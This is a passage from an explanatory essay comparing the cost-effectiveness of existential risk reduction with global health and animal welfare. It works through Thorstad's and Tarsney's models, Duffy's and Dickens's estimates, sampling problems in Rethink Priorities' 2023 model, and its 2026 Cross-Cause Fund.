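The main reply to all three corrections appeals to uncertainty. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's results remove the huge expected value only for someone who is almost sure that risk will never fall close to zero, and that such confidence is hard to justify. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

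Even a small chance that extinction risk will fall can account for most of the expected value of reducing it now. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that the risk will stay at one in six per century and a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% per century after this one. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point this century is then worth 0.99 × 0.0006 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0106 centuries. This is 18 times the value under constant risk, and it comes to $700 billion at the price of nets. The favourable case provides more than half the expected value once its probability exceeds 0.06%.

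The same reasoning applies to disagreement about a constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* considers annual risks of 0.1%, the economist Nicholas Stern's figure, and 0.01%, which Yew-Kwang Ng prefers. Humanity would last about 1,000 years on average at the first and 10,000 at the second. If both are equally credible, the expected duration is 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's, would give the same duration. Averaging the two risks instead would give only about 1,800 years.

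Thorstad's corrections are therefore right about futures in which the danger continues, and they refute any claim that high risk alone makes prevention astronomically valuable. But they do not show that the expected value of prevention is small. Thorstad would also need to show that the probability of a safe and populous future is well below 1%, and raising doubts about three arguments for such a future is not enough to show that. The replies also support only a limited conclusion, because they make the value of reducing extinction risk by one basis point depend almost entirely on the probability of such a future, which nobody knows how to estimate.

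### When effects wash out

A separate worry is that nobody can predict the effects of an action over thousands of years. The expected difference between two actions may fade so quickly that near-term effects decide which is better, which Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* notes that the measurable effects of health programmes last for years or decades, and argues that the benefit of a cut in extinction risk will probably fade quickly too.

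Greaves and MacAskill argue that a health programme's benefits can fade as conditions change, whereas extinction is permanent. Humanity would almost certainly not evolve again, but if it survived, it might last a very long time. This is a reason to expect preventing extinction to have some lasting effect, but it doesn't establish how long that effect would last.

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), builds the fading into a model. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One buys 10,000 healthy years of life through public health programmes. The other slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years. After that date, an event in any year may cancel the difference. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve and take its place. If such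 events happen at a rate q per year, the chance that the original difference still matters after t years is about e^(−qt). The long-term benefit is

**gain in the chance of survival × the sum over all years of (value in year t × e^(−qt))**

Value grows in this model as people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within reach rises with the cube of time, so the result depends on whether this growth outweighs the fading. According to Thorstad's account, spending on survival is the better option if the yearly rate of cancelling events is below 0.0135%, or about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then supposes that settlers need 1,000 years to fill each new planet before moving on. This slows the expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light, so the rate has to be below 0.145% per century. If humanity stayed on Earth at about its present size, the same formula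 would require a yearly rate below roughly one in 100 million.

These thresholds make spending on survival look fragile because they rest on a very pessimistic assumption about what money can do. They imply that $1 million raises the chance of survival by only about 2 in 100 trillion, or $5 quadrillion per basis point. That is 500,000 times the $10 billion that Greaves and MacAskill assume for AI. With their figure, spending on survival would be the better use of money even if humanity never left Earth and cancelling events had a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Uncertainty about the cost of cutting risk can therefore matter as much as uncertainty about the next million years.

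Tarsney concludes that the case for prioritising the long-term future is fairly robust for a donor who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible assumptions the case rests on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits, so its strength also depends on the donor's attitude to such gambles.

### How good the future would be

All these models assume that survival is good. The letter v stands for value, but most of the estimates measure it in lives or years, and a future year of life could be much better or worse than one today. Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone confident that survival is good needs to know how good it is before deciding how much to spend on it. If future lives were a tenth as good as a model assumes, the part of the value of a basis point of risk reduction that comes from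 those lives would fall by nine-tenths, and if suffering outweighed everything good, preventing extinction would do harm.

Donors can also try to improve the quality of the future. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill separates the chance that humanity survives from how much of its potential it achieves if it does. For example, suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving humanity would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value is then 0.8 × 10%, or 8% of the best feasible future's value. Removing all extinction risk would increase this to 10%, whereas doubling the quality of the future to 20%, with the risk unchanged, would increase it to 16%.

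The example doesn't show which improvement costs less, and improving the quality of the distant future may be even harder than preventing extinction, because gains such as a better constitution or a wider concern for animals can disappear within a few generations. Greaves and MacAskill look for changes that would last, and give the example of a dictator who uses superintelligent AI to defeat all rivals and then hands power to an AI with the same goals. The resulting state could spread through space and contain vast numbers of conscious beings, so it would count as a success in a model that counted lives. Work that made such a takeover less likely might be worth as much as a large cut in extinction risk, even if it left that risk unchanged.

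## Which inputs decide whether existential risk work outranks global health?

A donor choosing between existential risk and global health can combine the estimates so far into one ratio:

**ratio = (cost per life saved × people counted × 0.0001) ÷ cost per basis point**

The term in brackets is the cost of saving the same number of lives through a health charity. If the ratio is above 1, a dollar does more good in risk work than in global health, and if it is below 1, the reverse is true. At $5,000 per life and with 8 billion people counted, the bracketed term is $4 billion. If reducing risk by one basis point costs $1 billion, the ratio is 4.

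Setting the ratio to 1 gives the break-even price. An 80,000 Hours newsletter, which a commenter quotes under Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), gives this price as $234 billion per percentage point of risk reduction, or $2.34 billion per basis point. The formula gives the same answer for 7.8 billion people at $3,000 per life saved. The newsletter's guess was that $234 billion would buy a percentage point, since the world was then spending less than $300 million a year on the top priorities.

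The table starts from the ratio of 4 and changes one input at a time:

| Input | New value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | | 4 |
| Cost per life saved | $3,500 | 2.8 |
| | $8,000 | 6.4 |
| Cost per basis point | $100 million | 40 |
| | $20 billion | 0.2 |
| Chance of backfire | 25% | 2 |
| | 45% | 0.4 |
| Years of life instead of lives | 32.5 per living person, 60 per child | 2.2 |
| Future people | Everyone in the next 150 years | 10 |
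| | All generations, at a constant risk of one in six per century | 40 |
| | All generations, if risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one | 66,000 |
| | 10^24 future lives | 500 trillion |

The backfire rows assume that a failure does as much harm as a success does good. The rows for future people use the values of the future calculated earlier and a cost of $83 per healthy year for nets. The last of these rows instead counts lives, at $5,000 each.

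### From a factor of two to many orders of magnitude

The cost of saving a life rarely changes the ratio of the two causes' cost-effectiveness by more than a factor of two, even between grants. In March 2024, GiveWell funded the same malaria medicine at around $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

Funders' standards can move by a similar amount within a year. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving announced that it would pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, twice its previous limit, because it expected much more money for global health in future. GiveWell had already lowered its bar from eight times its benchmark to six times. Lower bars for health grants favour risk work. Reducing existential risk by one basis point saves about 26 million years of life among people now alive, so Coefficient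 Giving's change raises the break-even price of that reduction from $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion.

Counting years instead of lives roughly halves the ratio, because the children whom nets save have longer left to live than the average person.

The cost per basis point matters far more. NunoSempere's range for AI safety work, $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, gives ratios from about 2,200 down to 3.2, and Cotra's $20 billion gives a ratio below 1. This input alone can therefore decide the answer for a donor who counts only living people, yet it has the least evidence behind it of any input.

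The possibility that existential risk work backfires has a modest effect on the ratio until its probability approaches one half. Above one half, the ratio is negative, and counting future people makes it more negative, because a longer future multiplies the harm as well as the benefit.

In these models, benefits to future generations can outweigh everything else. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, which covers the data behind the 2026 model, warns that some extinction-risk funds produce values in the trillions or higher for distant periods, while near-term health work produces values in the thousands. GiveWell's fund can therefore look like a flat line on a chart that shows both.

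A donor who gives the time of perils hypothesis a 1% chance, and otherwise expects constant risk, values a basis point of risk reduction at about $700 billion. Most published estimates of what a basis point costs are far lower, so refining them would rarely change this donor's choice. The choice depends on whether the project lowers risk on balance, and on whether the donor is willing to act on a 1% chance of a very large benefit.

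### Counting the next few generations

In a 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy examined whether existential risk work could compete with other causes without relying on space settlement, digital minds or the distant future. She counted everyone who lives during the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the end of the lives of the grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren of someone now in their early twenties. She assumed that population and quality of life would stay near their present levels or rise slightly.

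Duffy invented twelve risk projects, each costing $100 million. Every project has some chance of changing the risk at all and, if it does, some chance of lowering it. A project that backfires does between a tenth of the good that success would have done and, in the riskiest cases, an equal amount of harm. Seven of the twelve show the spread:

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points per $1 billion if it succeeds | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
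|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50 to 150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500 to 1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |

Projects 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, but Project 7 will probably help a little, while Project 9 has an 80% chance of doing nothing and a 9% chance of doing harm.

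For comparison, Duffy estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, averts 19.1 DALYs per $1,000, or about $52 per DALY. Because the estimates are rough, she calls two options competitive if their cost-effectiveness is within a factor of ten. By that standard, nets compete with Projects 1 and 3. A risk project becomes ten times as cost-effective as nets when it reduces existential risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, or one basis point per $670 million. Projects 7 and 9 are more than 40 times as cost-effective as nets.

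The animal campaigns are much harder to beat. Duffy included cage-free campaigns, which press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and two farmed shrimp projects: stunning shrimp before slaughter and a hypothetical effort to reduce ammonia in their water. Their value depends on each species' welfare range, meaning how good or bad its experiences can be compared with a human's. Estimates based on Rethink Priorities' own research average 0.29 for hens and 0.44 for shrimp, if they are sentient. Duffy also tried much lower values, from 0.01 to 0.04 for hens and 0.001 to 0.01 for shrimp.

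Her results imply that each basis point is worth about 118 million healthy years. Dividing that by what each alternative achieves gives the price at which risk work would match it:

| Alternative | Healthy years per $1,000 | Matching price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Shrimp, ammonia (Rethink Priorities' ranges) | 1,471 | $80 million |
| Cage-free campaigns (Rethink Priorities' ranges) | 1,132 | $104 million |
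| Cage-free campaigns (low ranges) | 73 | $1.6 billion |
| Shrimp, stunning (Rethink Priorities' ranges) | 38 | $3.1 billion |
| Malaria nets | 19.1 | $6.2 billion |
| Shrimp, ammonia (low ranges) | 18.5 | $6.4 billion |
| Shrimp, stunning (low ranges) | 0.5 | $240 billion |

Changing the welfare ranges shifts the matching price by a factor of fifteen for hens and about eighty for the ammonia project. With Rethink Priorities' ranges, Project 11 is the only one of the twelve projects that beats cage-free campaigns by more than a factor of ten.

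Duffy calls Projects 10, 11 and 12 implausible because she thinks they reduce risk by more than even optimistic researchers expect. She also doubts that anyone will soon find a project with an 81% chance of reducing risk so cheaply. Their expected costs are about $14 million, $1.8 million and $18 million per basis point. In NunoSempere's most optimistic case, AI safety research costs as little as Duffy's most implausible project. At his median of $26.7 million, risk work would be about four times as good as cage-free campaigns, even with the higher welfare ranges. Whether risk work outranks cage-free campaigns therefore depends on guesses about both hens' welfare ranges and the cost of reducing risk.

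Duffy's assumptions also favour risk work in some ways. She assumes that every project does good on average, and the chances she gives projects of having some effect are high for a $100 million grant. Her figure of 118 million years is close to 8 billion people × 150 years × 0.0001, so she counts nearly the whole period as lost if a catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe were equally likely to come at any time in those 150 years, it would destroy only half of them on average, and all the matching prices would halve. Duffy acknowledges that timing matters and that her model leaves it out. The model also leaves out how returns change as spending grows, in every cause.

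The study treats animals inconsistently, because it fully counts the benefits of a campaign to hens but ignores how human survival would affect animals. A commenter on Lifland's post asked whether the estimate for extinction from AI should include the end of all animal suffering and pleasure, and suggested that this might reverse the estimate's sign. Anyone who accepts the higher welfare ranges has a strong reason to ask the same question, since humans farm animals in enormous numbers.

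### A saved child may have fewer years left

Near-term danger also changes the health side of the comparison. Suppose a net saves a child who would otherwise live another 60 years, and there is a probability p that everyone dies in ten years' time. The child can expect

**10 + (1 − p) × 50 years**

At $5,000 per life saved, the cost of each expected year rises with the danger:

| Chance of extinction in ten years' time | Expected years for the child | Cost per year |
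|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | $83 |
| 20% | 50 | $100 |
| 50% | 35 | $143 |
| 90% | 15 | $333 |
| 100% | 10 | $500 |

Cutting this risk by a basis point saves the same number of life-years whatever p is, provided the risk was at least a basis point before the cut. A 20% chance of extinction therefore raises the ratio by only a fifth, and a 50% chance raises it by about 70%. Even near-certain extinction raises it only sixfold, much less than switching from one published estimate of the cost per basis point to another.

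A commenter on SoGive's post gave a more extreme example. If saving a life normally adds about 40 years but everyone has only five left, health work becomes one-eighth as cost-effective, and a charity would have to save a life for £625 to do as much good as it now does for £5,000. This example treats the catastrophe as certain. For a catastrophe that is only possible, a reply to *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?* suggests adding the annual risk to GiveWell's discount rate. A 20% risk over 20 years adds about one percentage point a year. If that extra 1% applied throughout a 60-year life, life expectancy would fall to about 45 years. If the danger ended after 20 years, it would fall only to about 50, so a permanent discount rate overstates the loss from a temporary danger.

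The effect can be larger for programmes whose benefits arrive late. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (2022) argued that GiveWell's discount rate, then 4% a year, was too low for anyone who expected transformative AI (AI that radically changes the world) within a few decades. Political upheaval, catastrophe and other major changes accounted for 1.4 points of that rate, but a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 implies a 3.8% chance each year. Raising the total rate to 7% would cut the estimated value of deworming, which comes largely from higher incomes in adulthood, by 45% to 46%.

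Commenters on the post thought this went too far for charities that save lives. They argued that AI could transform rich countries years before it changed much for the poorest, and that if it went well, the children a charity saves might live longer and better lives. They thought only the chance of extinction or global catastrophe should reduce the value of a life saved. Longer lives would not do much to favour nets over risk work, though, since the people risk work saves would also live longer.

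Short AI timelines can be a reason to spend more on health now. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for health grants later. This is a secondary reason for it to spend a fixed health budget sooner, even though a saved child may have fewer years to live.

### Inputs that move together

Changing one input at a time hides the links between them. The assumed risk from AI, for example, affects AI work, other risk work and global health all at once. Take an AI catastrophe that may come in ten years, a project that removes 1% of that risk, and another that cuts the risk of an extinction-level pandemic some years after that:

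| | AI risk of 5% | AI risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the AI project removes | 5 basis points | 50 basis points |
| Chance that people survive AI and can benefit from the pandemic project | 95% | 50% |
| Expected years for a child saved by a net | 57.5 | 35 |

Moving from the left column to the right makes the AI project about 16 times as good relative to nets. The pandemic project becomes about 14% worse relative to nets, because the danger from AI reduces the pandemic project's benefits slightly more than it reduces the benefits of nets. A donor who becomes more worried about AI therefore has a stronger case for AI work, but not for existential risk work in general. Thorstad's point about background risk applies here within a single lifetime.

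The example assumes the project removes 1% of AI risk however high that risk is, but people who think the risk is very high often think so because they expect the problem to be hard. If the project instead improves the odds of survival by 1%, it removes about 25 basis points of risk when the risk is 50%, but only about 5 when the risk is 5% or 95%. Raising the assumed risk from 50% to 95% would then make the AI project much less valuable.

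Some projects address several risks at once. An AI system, or a person using one, might cause a catastrophe with an engineered pathogen. Stocks of protective equipment would help against that and against an ordinary laboratory leak, so greater danger from AI could raise the value of the equipment instead of lowering it.

Models have to include these links somehow. When Rethink Priorities launched its fund in May 2026, it reduced the scores of non-AI funds by the chance of a near-term AI catastrophe. Its *Methodology* also warns that small changes in how a user divides extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear threats can shift large parts of the recommended budget. Suppose the total risk is 20% and AI's share of it rises from half to four-fifths. The risk from AI rises from 10% to 16%, and the risk from everything else falls from 10% to 4%. If each project removes a fixed share of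 its own risk, the value of AI work relative to other risk work quadruples, even though the total risk is unchanged.

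## How did the first full cross-cause models work, and what did they find?

Michael Dickens built an early model of health, animal and existential risk work in 2016 to help decide where to donate. Rethink Priorities released a much larger one in 2023, which Dickens helped write. Both let users replace the inputs with their own. Dickens's model marks down speculative estimates, while the 2023 model shows how widely the results could vary.

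### Marking down speculative estimates

*A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2016) presents its model as a spreadsheet. For most inputs, the user enters a range that they are 80% sure contains the true value. Each cause has its own sheet, and another estimates the value of the far future by weighting several scenarios by their probability. The unit of value is the direct benefit of giving the same money to the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly.

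A donor who picks the highest estimate will often pick the one with the largest error. Dickens had earlier adjusted for this by intuition. By some estimates, vegetarian advertising was at least ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets, but the evidence was weak, so he cut the advantage to twofold without a firm reason for that number.

The model replaces this intuition with a prior distribution, which describes the likely value of a project of a given kind before anyone has studied it. It then combines the prior with the estimate for the project. Dickens (2016) explains in *On Priors* that stronger evidence allows more confidence that a project is better than the prior suggests.

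Dickens assumed that errors multiply, so an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The adjustment then amounts to a weighted average of logarithms:

**log(adjusted median) = w × log(estimate) + (1 − w) × log(prior median)**

The weight w depends on the spread of the prior and the likely error of the estimate, both measured in powers of ten:

**w = prior spread² ÷ (prior spread² + estimate error²)**

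Dickens usually set the prior spread at half a power of ten, which puts about two-thirds of projects within a factor of three of the median. Suppose the median project is as good as cash transfers, and a new project has an estimate of 10,000 times as good:

| Typical error in the estimate | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted median |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 50% | 100 |
| Factor of 10 | 20% | 6.3 |
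| Factor of 100 | 6% | 1.7 |

Dickens ranked projects by their expected value after this adjustment, which in these cases is up to twice the median.

The adjustment reversed the order of Dickens's top causes. Before it, AI safety research looked about 100 times as good as animal advocacy, but the estimate for AI safety was much less certain. Afterwards, animal advocacy was worth about 20,000 times the direct benefit of cash transfers, and AI safety research about 10,000 times. Persuading AI researchers to care about animals at first ranked above both, at 100,000 times, but Dickens then found an arithmetic error, and correcting it moved this option slightly below AI safety research.

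These large numbers depended heavily on the priors. Dickens set the prior median at 10 for animal advocacy and 100 for effects on the far future. With a prior median of 1 for everything, the results fell to 240 for animal advocacy and 119 for AI safety research, about 80 times lower. The ranking of the two also depended on a remote scenario in which a future civilisation fills space with matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. If animal advocacy did not make that scenario more likely, AI safety research came out three times as good.

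Dickens was more confident that campaigns against cages for hens do more direct good than malaria nets. With the prior median at 1, nets scored 7.5. The campaigns scored 50 if a hen's suffering counted for a hundredth of a human's, and 6.5 if it counted for a ten-thousandth. Valuing hens 100 times less lowered the score only about eightfold because Dickens left the prior unchanged. But someone who values hens 100 times less should also expect animal campaigns to do 100 times less good before seeing any estimate. Changing the prior to match would lower the score 100-fold, and nets would score higher well before a hen's weight fell to a ten-thousandth.

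Carl Shulman criticised many of Dickens's far-future inputs. Dickens gave factory farming on a cosmic scale a 30% chance, although a civilisation that advanced could presumably make food more cheaply without animals. The inputs also implied that matter designed to produce happiness would produce it less efficiently than insects do. The estimate for online vegetarian advertising implied that past spending had already created millions of vegetarians, which Shulman called "falsifiable-with-the-naked-eye territory".

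Dickens agreed with most of these points and said he would change the spreadsheet. The prior could not have caught all the errors, because it marks down an estimate only for the uncertainty that the user enters. Dickens had entered no uncertainty about the well-being of each kind of being, so the prior did not mark down the estimate any further for mistakes there.

### How the 2023 model produces a number

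*Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* (Shiller, November 2023) introduced an online tool of the same name. Users choose a project and give each input a probability distribution, or keep the default. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws 150,000 sets of inputs, and the model reports the average and spread of the results in DALYs averted, or their equivalent, per $1,000 at the current margin. Averaging the cost per DALY would have the same flaw as averaging the cost per basis point, because both costs are infinite whenever a project achieves nothing.

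Each cause has its own sub-model:

- **Global health.** The model takes existing estimates, such as GiveWell's, and adds a range of uncertainty around them. It does not work out the benefits itself.
- **Animal welfare.** The main inputs are the number of animals farmed, the share that a project affects, the improvement in their welfare and the cost. The model converts the result into human terms using the species' welfare range and the probability that it is sentient.
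- **Existential risk.** The model compares the years of human life lived with the project and without it. It counts both extinction and smaller catastrophes, and assumes that a project changes the risk for a few decades at most.

Each run of the model also randomly determines whether a project succeeds. If a campaign would avert 100 DALYs but has a 30% chance of failing, the 2023 model records 100 DALYs in about 70% of runs and zero in the rest. A simpler model would record 70 DALYs in every run, which gives the same average but doesn't show how often the money achieves nothing. Rethink Priorities needed that information for its studies of donors who dislike risk.

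Projects against existential risk can also backfire. One default project, a "megaproject" on AI misalignment costing at least $8 billion, has a 2.7% chance of having any effect, and a 70% chance that any effect it has is good. It therefore has about a 1.9% chance of lowering the risk and a 0.8% chance of raising it. Even if it lowers the risk, it changes the outcome of a run only when it prevents a catastrophe. NunoSempere thought $8 billion could achieve more. Shiller replied that the technical problem might be too hard for money to solve, or so easy that the money was unnecessary, and that getting companies and governments to adopt a solution would also be difficult.

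By default, the model stops counting in 3023 and assumes that people stay on Earth until then. The thousand-year limit was a compromise within the team. One commenter thought it was far too short for anyone who values the distant future, and several times too long for a case based on people alive now and their near descendants.

Users can extend the limit and set a yearly extinction risk for each future era. In that case, people in the model eventually settle other star systems, spreading at the same speed in every direction. Users choose that speed, the density of habitable systems and the population of each.

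### What the default settings gave

Vasco Grilo, commenting on Shiller's overview, listed the average results for the default projects. They include:

| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 2 |
| Health charity at GiveWell's bar | 21 |
| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 10 |
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp farms | 397 |
| Cage-free campaign for hens | 714 |
| Small project against natural disasters | 1,558 |
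| Small project on AI misalignment | 1,718 |
| Small project on biological risk | 8,915 |
| Small project on nuclear safety | 48,000 |
| Small project on AI misuse | 269,000 |

In the model, the cage-free campaign is 34 times as good as the health charity, largely because of the moral weights Rethink Priorities had already chosen. Shiller conceded to Grilo that this should not have been a surprise. The same weights do not favour every animal project. Laura Duffy, who worked on the model, explained that stunning scores poorly because slaughter is brief, whereas cages and polluted water harm animals for much of their lives.

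The results for existential risk changed from run to run, and Grilo expected only their order of magnitude to be right. He also found it suspicious that preventing natural disasters scored almost as well as work on AI misalignment, since natural disasters are very unlikely to cause extinction. Shiller answered that much of the value of the natural-disaster and biological projects came from preventing smaller catastrophes, which matter more when the model covers only the next thousand years. He also advised users to put "very little trust" in the default values, which the team had intended to be authoritative but failed to agree on.

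With a longer future, existential risk projects had by far the highest expected value. Rethink Priorities found that the result depended mainly on when humanity's descendants die out and how fast they spread through space. Once people spread to other stars, the population grows with the cube of time, as in Tarsney's model. It also grows with the cube of the speed, so doubling the speed multiplies the population by eight. Doubling the time before extinction multiplies the total years of life by 16, because there are more years and the later ones have more people. Doubling the value of each life only doubles the total value. As in Muñoz Morán's model, the largest values come from futures that combine rapid growth with long survival.

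Futures with rapid expansion are so large that even a small chance of one gives work on existential risk an enormous expected value. The cage-free campaign's score does not change when the user extends the time limit, because the model leaves out the long-run effects of animal and health work. Several commenters thought this omission made the comparison unfair.

### Why 150,000 samples were too few

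When the model allowed a long future, the average value of a risk project swung between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 samples to the next. The average stabilized only after billions of samples.

An invented lottery shows how this can happen. Each ticket has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having any effect. If it has one, there is a 75% chance that the holder wins $10 million and a 25% chance that the holder loses $10 million. The expected value of a ticket is

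**0.00001 × (0.75 − 0.25) × $10 million = $50**

Now suppose somebody tries to find this value by drawing 150,000 tickets and taking the average. Only one or two of the tickets will usually have an effect, so the average depends almost entirely on luck:

| Average over 150,000 tickets | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|
| Below zero | 12% |
| Zero | 33% |
| $67 | 31% |
| $133 or more | 24% |

No set of 150,000 tickets can give the correct answer of $50, and about one set in eight makes a good lottery look harmful. With 15 million tickets, the average would usually fall within about $8 of the true value.

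The problem is worse in the 2023 model because the size of the wins and losses also varies. Suppose one in every 1,000 of them is for $1 trillion instead of $10 million. The expected value of a ticket rises to about $5,050, nearly all of it from outcomes that occur once in 100 million tickets. Only about one in 670 sets of 150,000 tickets would contain such an outcome, and the average for that set would be in the millions of dollars, positive or negative. The other sets would miss most of the lottery's value. Even a billion tickets would contain only about ten trillion-dollar outcomes.

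Shiller explained the changing sign the same way. When a few results are vastly larger than the rest, the largest one determines whether the average is positive or negative. If a project backfires in a quarter of the cases where it matters, about a quarter of the sample sets may have a negative average.

The error can also make a project's estimated value too low. One user set the speed of expansion to 90% of the speed of light and let the future last 100 million years, yet a biological risk project scored only about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. The samples had apparently included smaller catastrophes that the project prevented, but no extinctions. When Shiller raised the probability of extinction, the project's estimated value became very large.

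The model can avoid much of this instability by calculating the project's effect on extinction risk directly and using simulations only to estimate the value of avoiding extinction, as another commenter, Dan Keys, suggested. In the first lottery, this means multiplying the probabilities by the prize, which gives $50 without drawing any tickets. Dickens said the team had considered more direct methods but lacked the time to make them work with every kind of distribution. He later wrote some of the code in his spare time.

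The swings are therefore a fault in the method of calculation and do not show that the project's expected value is close to zero or unknowable. But even a perfect calculation would depend on rare outcomes. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the wider research project, describes becoming more wary of such estimates because nobody can tell whether a one-in-a-million chance is really one in 100,000 or one in a billion. That range changes the expected value by a factor of 10,000.

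### Links between inputs that could reverse the result

Rethink Priorities warned that the model draws each input independently, even though some are probably related. In its most serious example, the expected value of reducing existential risk might be hugely negative if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity expands quickly into space.

Suppose slow and fast expansion are equally likely, and survival is worth 1 unit in the slow future and 1 million in the fast one. A project has a 40% chance of backfiring overall, and a failure does as much harm as a success does good. Measured in units of the risk it changes, its expected value depends on when it backfires:

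| Link between backfire and expansion | Chance of backfire if slow | Chance of backfire if fast | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | +100,000 |
| Backfire more likely with fast expansion | 20% | 60% | −100,000 |

Both cases have the same overall chance of backfire, so that figure alone can't distinguish them. The link is plausible for AI, because rapid progress could make a safety project more likely to strengthen a dangerous system and also let the survivors spread through space sooner. Rethink Priorities had no evidence that this link exists, but the possibility made it hesitant to accept the model's results.

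Another problem is that the model draws fresh values for each project, even when projects share an assumption, as Edo Arad pointed out. Suppose one hen campaign is always 20% better than another. If hens are sentient in the sample for the worse campaign but not in the one for the better campaign, the worse campaign looks better. Comparing them sample by sample would therefore make the choice look much less certain than it is, unless both used the same draws.

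The limits that users place on the distributions are also partly arbitrary. Raising the maximum expansion speed from 1% to 10% of the speed of light makes the largest future populations 1,000 times bigger, and there is little evidence for either limit. Rethink Priorities was surprised that rare combinations of extreme inputs accounted for much of the expected value of even some ordinary near-term projects. Some of these results were too extreme to fit on its charts.

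Wider distributions cannot make up for a missing part of the model. The model cannot represent a permanent tyranny or other outcomes as bad as extinction, and it leaves out projects to improve institutions or widen people's moral concern. Omitting a factor makes the range of results too narrow, and if that factor would reduce a project's value, the results will also be too optimistic.

### Objections to the defaults

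Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the model's defaults undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10^20. He thought surviving the time of perils might be worth 10^70 happy lives. Grilo replied that a population of about 10 billion could reach that total only if existential risk fell to around 10^-60 per century. Stein-Perlman expected a much larger population and argued, as others had in reply to Thorstad, that a small chance of near-perfect safety is enough to make the expected value very large.

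Shiller agreed that the model probably undervalued the far future, but pointed out that users could already choose expansion near the speed of light and a quintillion minds per star. He also doubted that larger numbers would change many decisions, because once the future is large, reducing existential risk has an overwhelming expected value, and a donor's choice depends on whether they will accept a very high chance of achieving nothing.

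Another commenter, calebp, objected that many users would keep the default values whatever the warnings said, including some of the people Rethink Priorities most wanted to influence. He suggested paying researchers to propose values and explain them. Shiller called this a fair criticism and suggested offering several sets of defaults that reflected different views. The tool could leave the choice of assumptions to its users, but Rethink Priorities had to commit to particular assumptions when it launched a fund in 2026 that divides donors' money among the three causes.

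## How does the 2026 Rethink Priorities model divide a budget?

Rethink Priorities launched its Cross-Cause Fund on 20 May 2026. The fund pools donations, passes them on to eight specialist funds, and uses a model to set each one's share:

| Cause | Funds | Units in which the model measures results |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | GiveWell's All Grants Fund; the Lead Exposure Action Fund | Years of life saved, years of disability averted, and doublings of one person's income for a year |
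| Animal welfare | The EA Animal Welfare Fund; the Navigation Fund's farm animal and cage-free funds | Years of suffering averted, counted separately for chickens, fish, shrimp and other invertebrates |
| Global catastrophic risk | Sentinel Bio (biosecurity); Longview Philanthropy's nuclear weapons and AI funds | Expected years of human life saved |

The Donor Compass, a free online tool, uses the same model to turn a user's views about animals, risk and the future into a recommended budget split. Rethink Priorities compares funds instead of individual projects partly because it cannot yet assess a wide range of projects itself.

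### How a fund gets its score

For each fund, Rethink Priorities estimates what another $1 million would achieve in the fund's own units. These estimates mix published figures with guesses. Laura Duffy explained how she built the estimate for cage-free campaigns in reply to a question from Vasco Grilo under a post on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*. She gave equal weight to two sources on the Humane League, an animal charity. A review by Animal Charity Evaluators implied an average of about 14 hens helped per dollar. The charity had reported 2 hens per dollar, which Duffy multiplied by 6 to 15 because the report left out the benefit of ending cages sooner. She then cut the result by 70%, since the next dollar probably does less than past dollars did. That gives roughly 2 × 10 × 0.3, or 6 hens per dollar, and averaging this with the review's 14 gives 10.

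Grilo replied that the reviewers' figure was also an average over past spending and should come down. The full 70% cut would only halve the combined estimate, to about 5 hens per dollar. Changing a hen's welfare range made a fifteenfold difference in Duffy's 2023 study.

The model arranges the estimates for each fund in a grid of six time periods and eight risk profiles. A risk profile is a rule for turning a range of possible outcomes into a single number. The neutral profile uses the expected value, while others give less weight to very unlikely benefits or more weight to harms.

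The model then scores every fund under several worldviews. A worldview combines moral weights, a risk profile and views about the far future, and Rethink Priorities gives each one a credence, or degree of belief. For each kind of benefit, the score is

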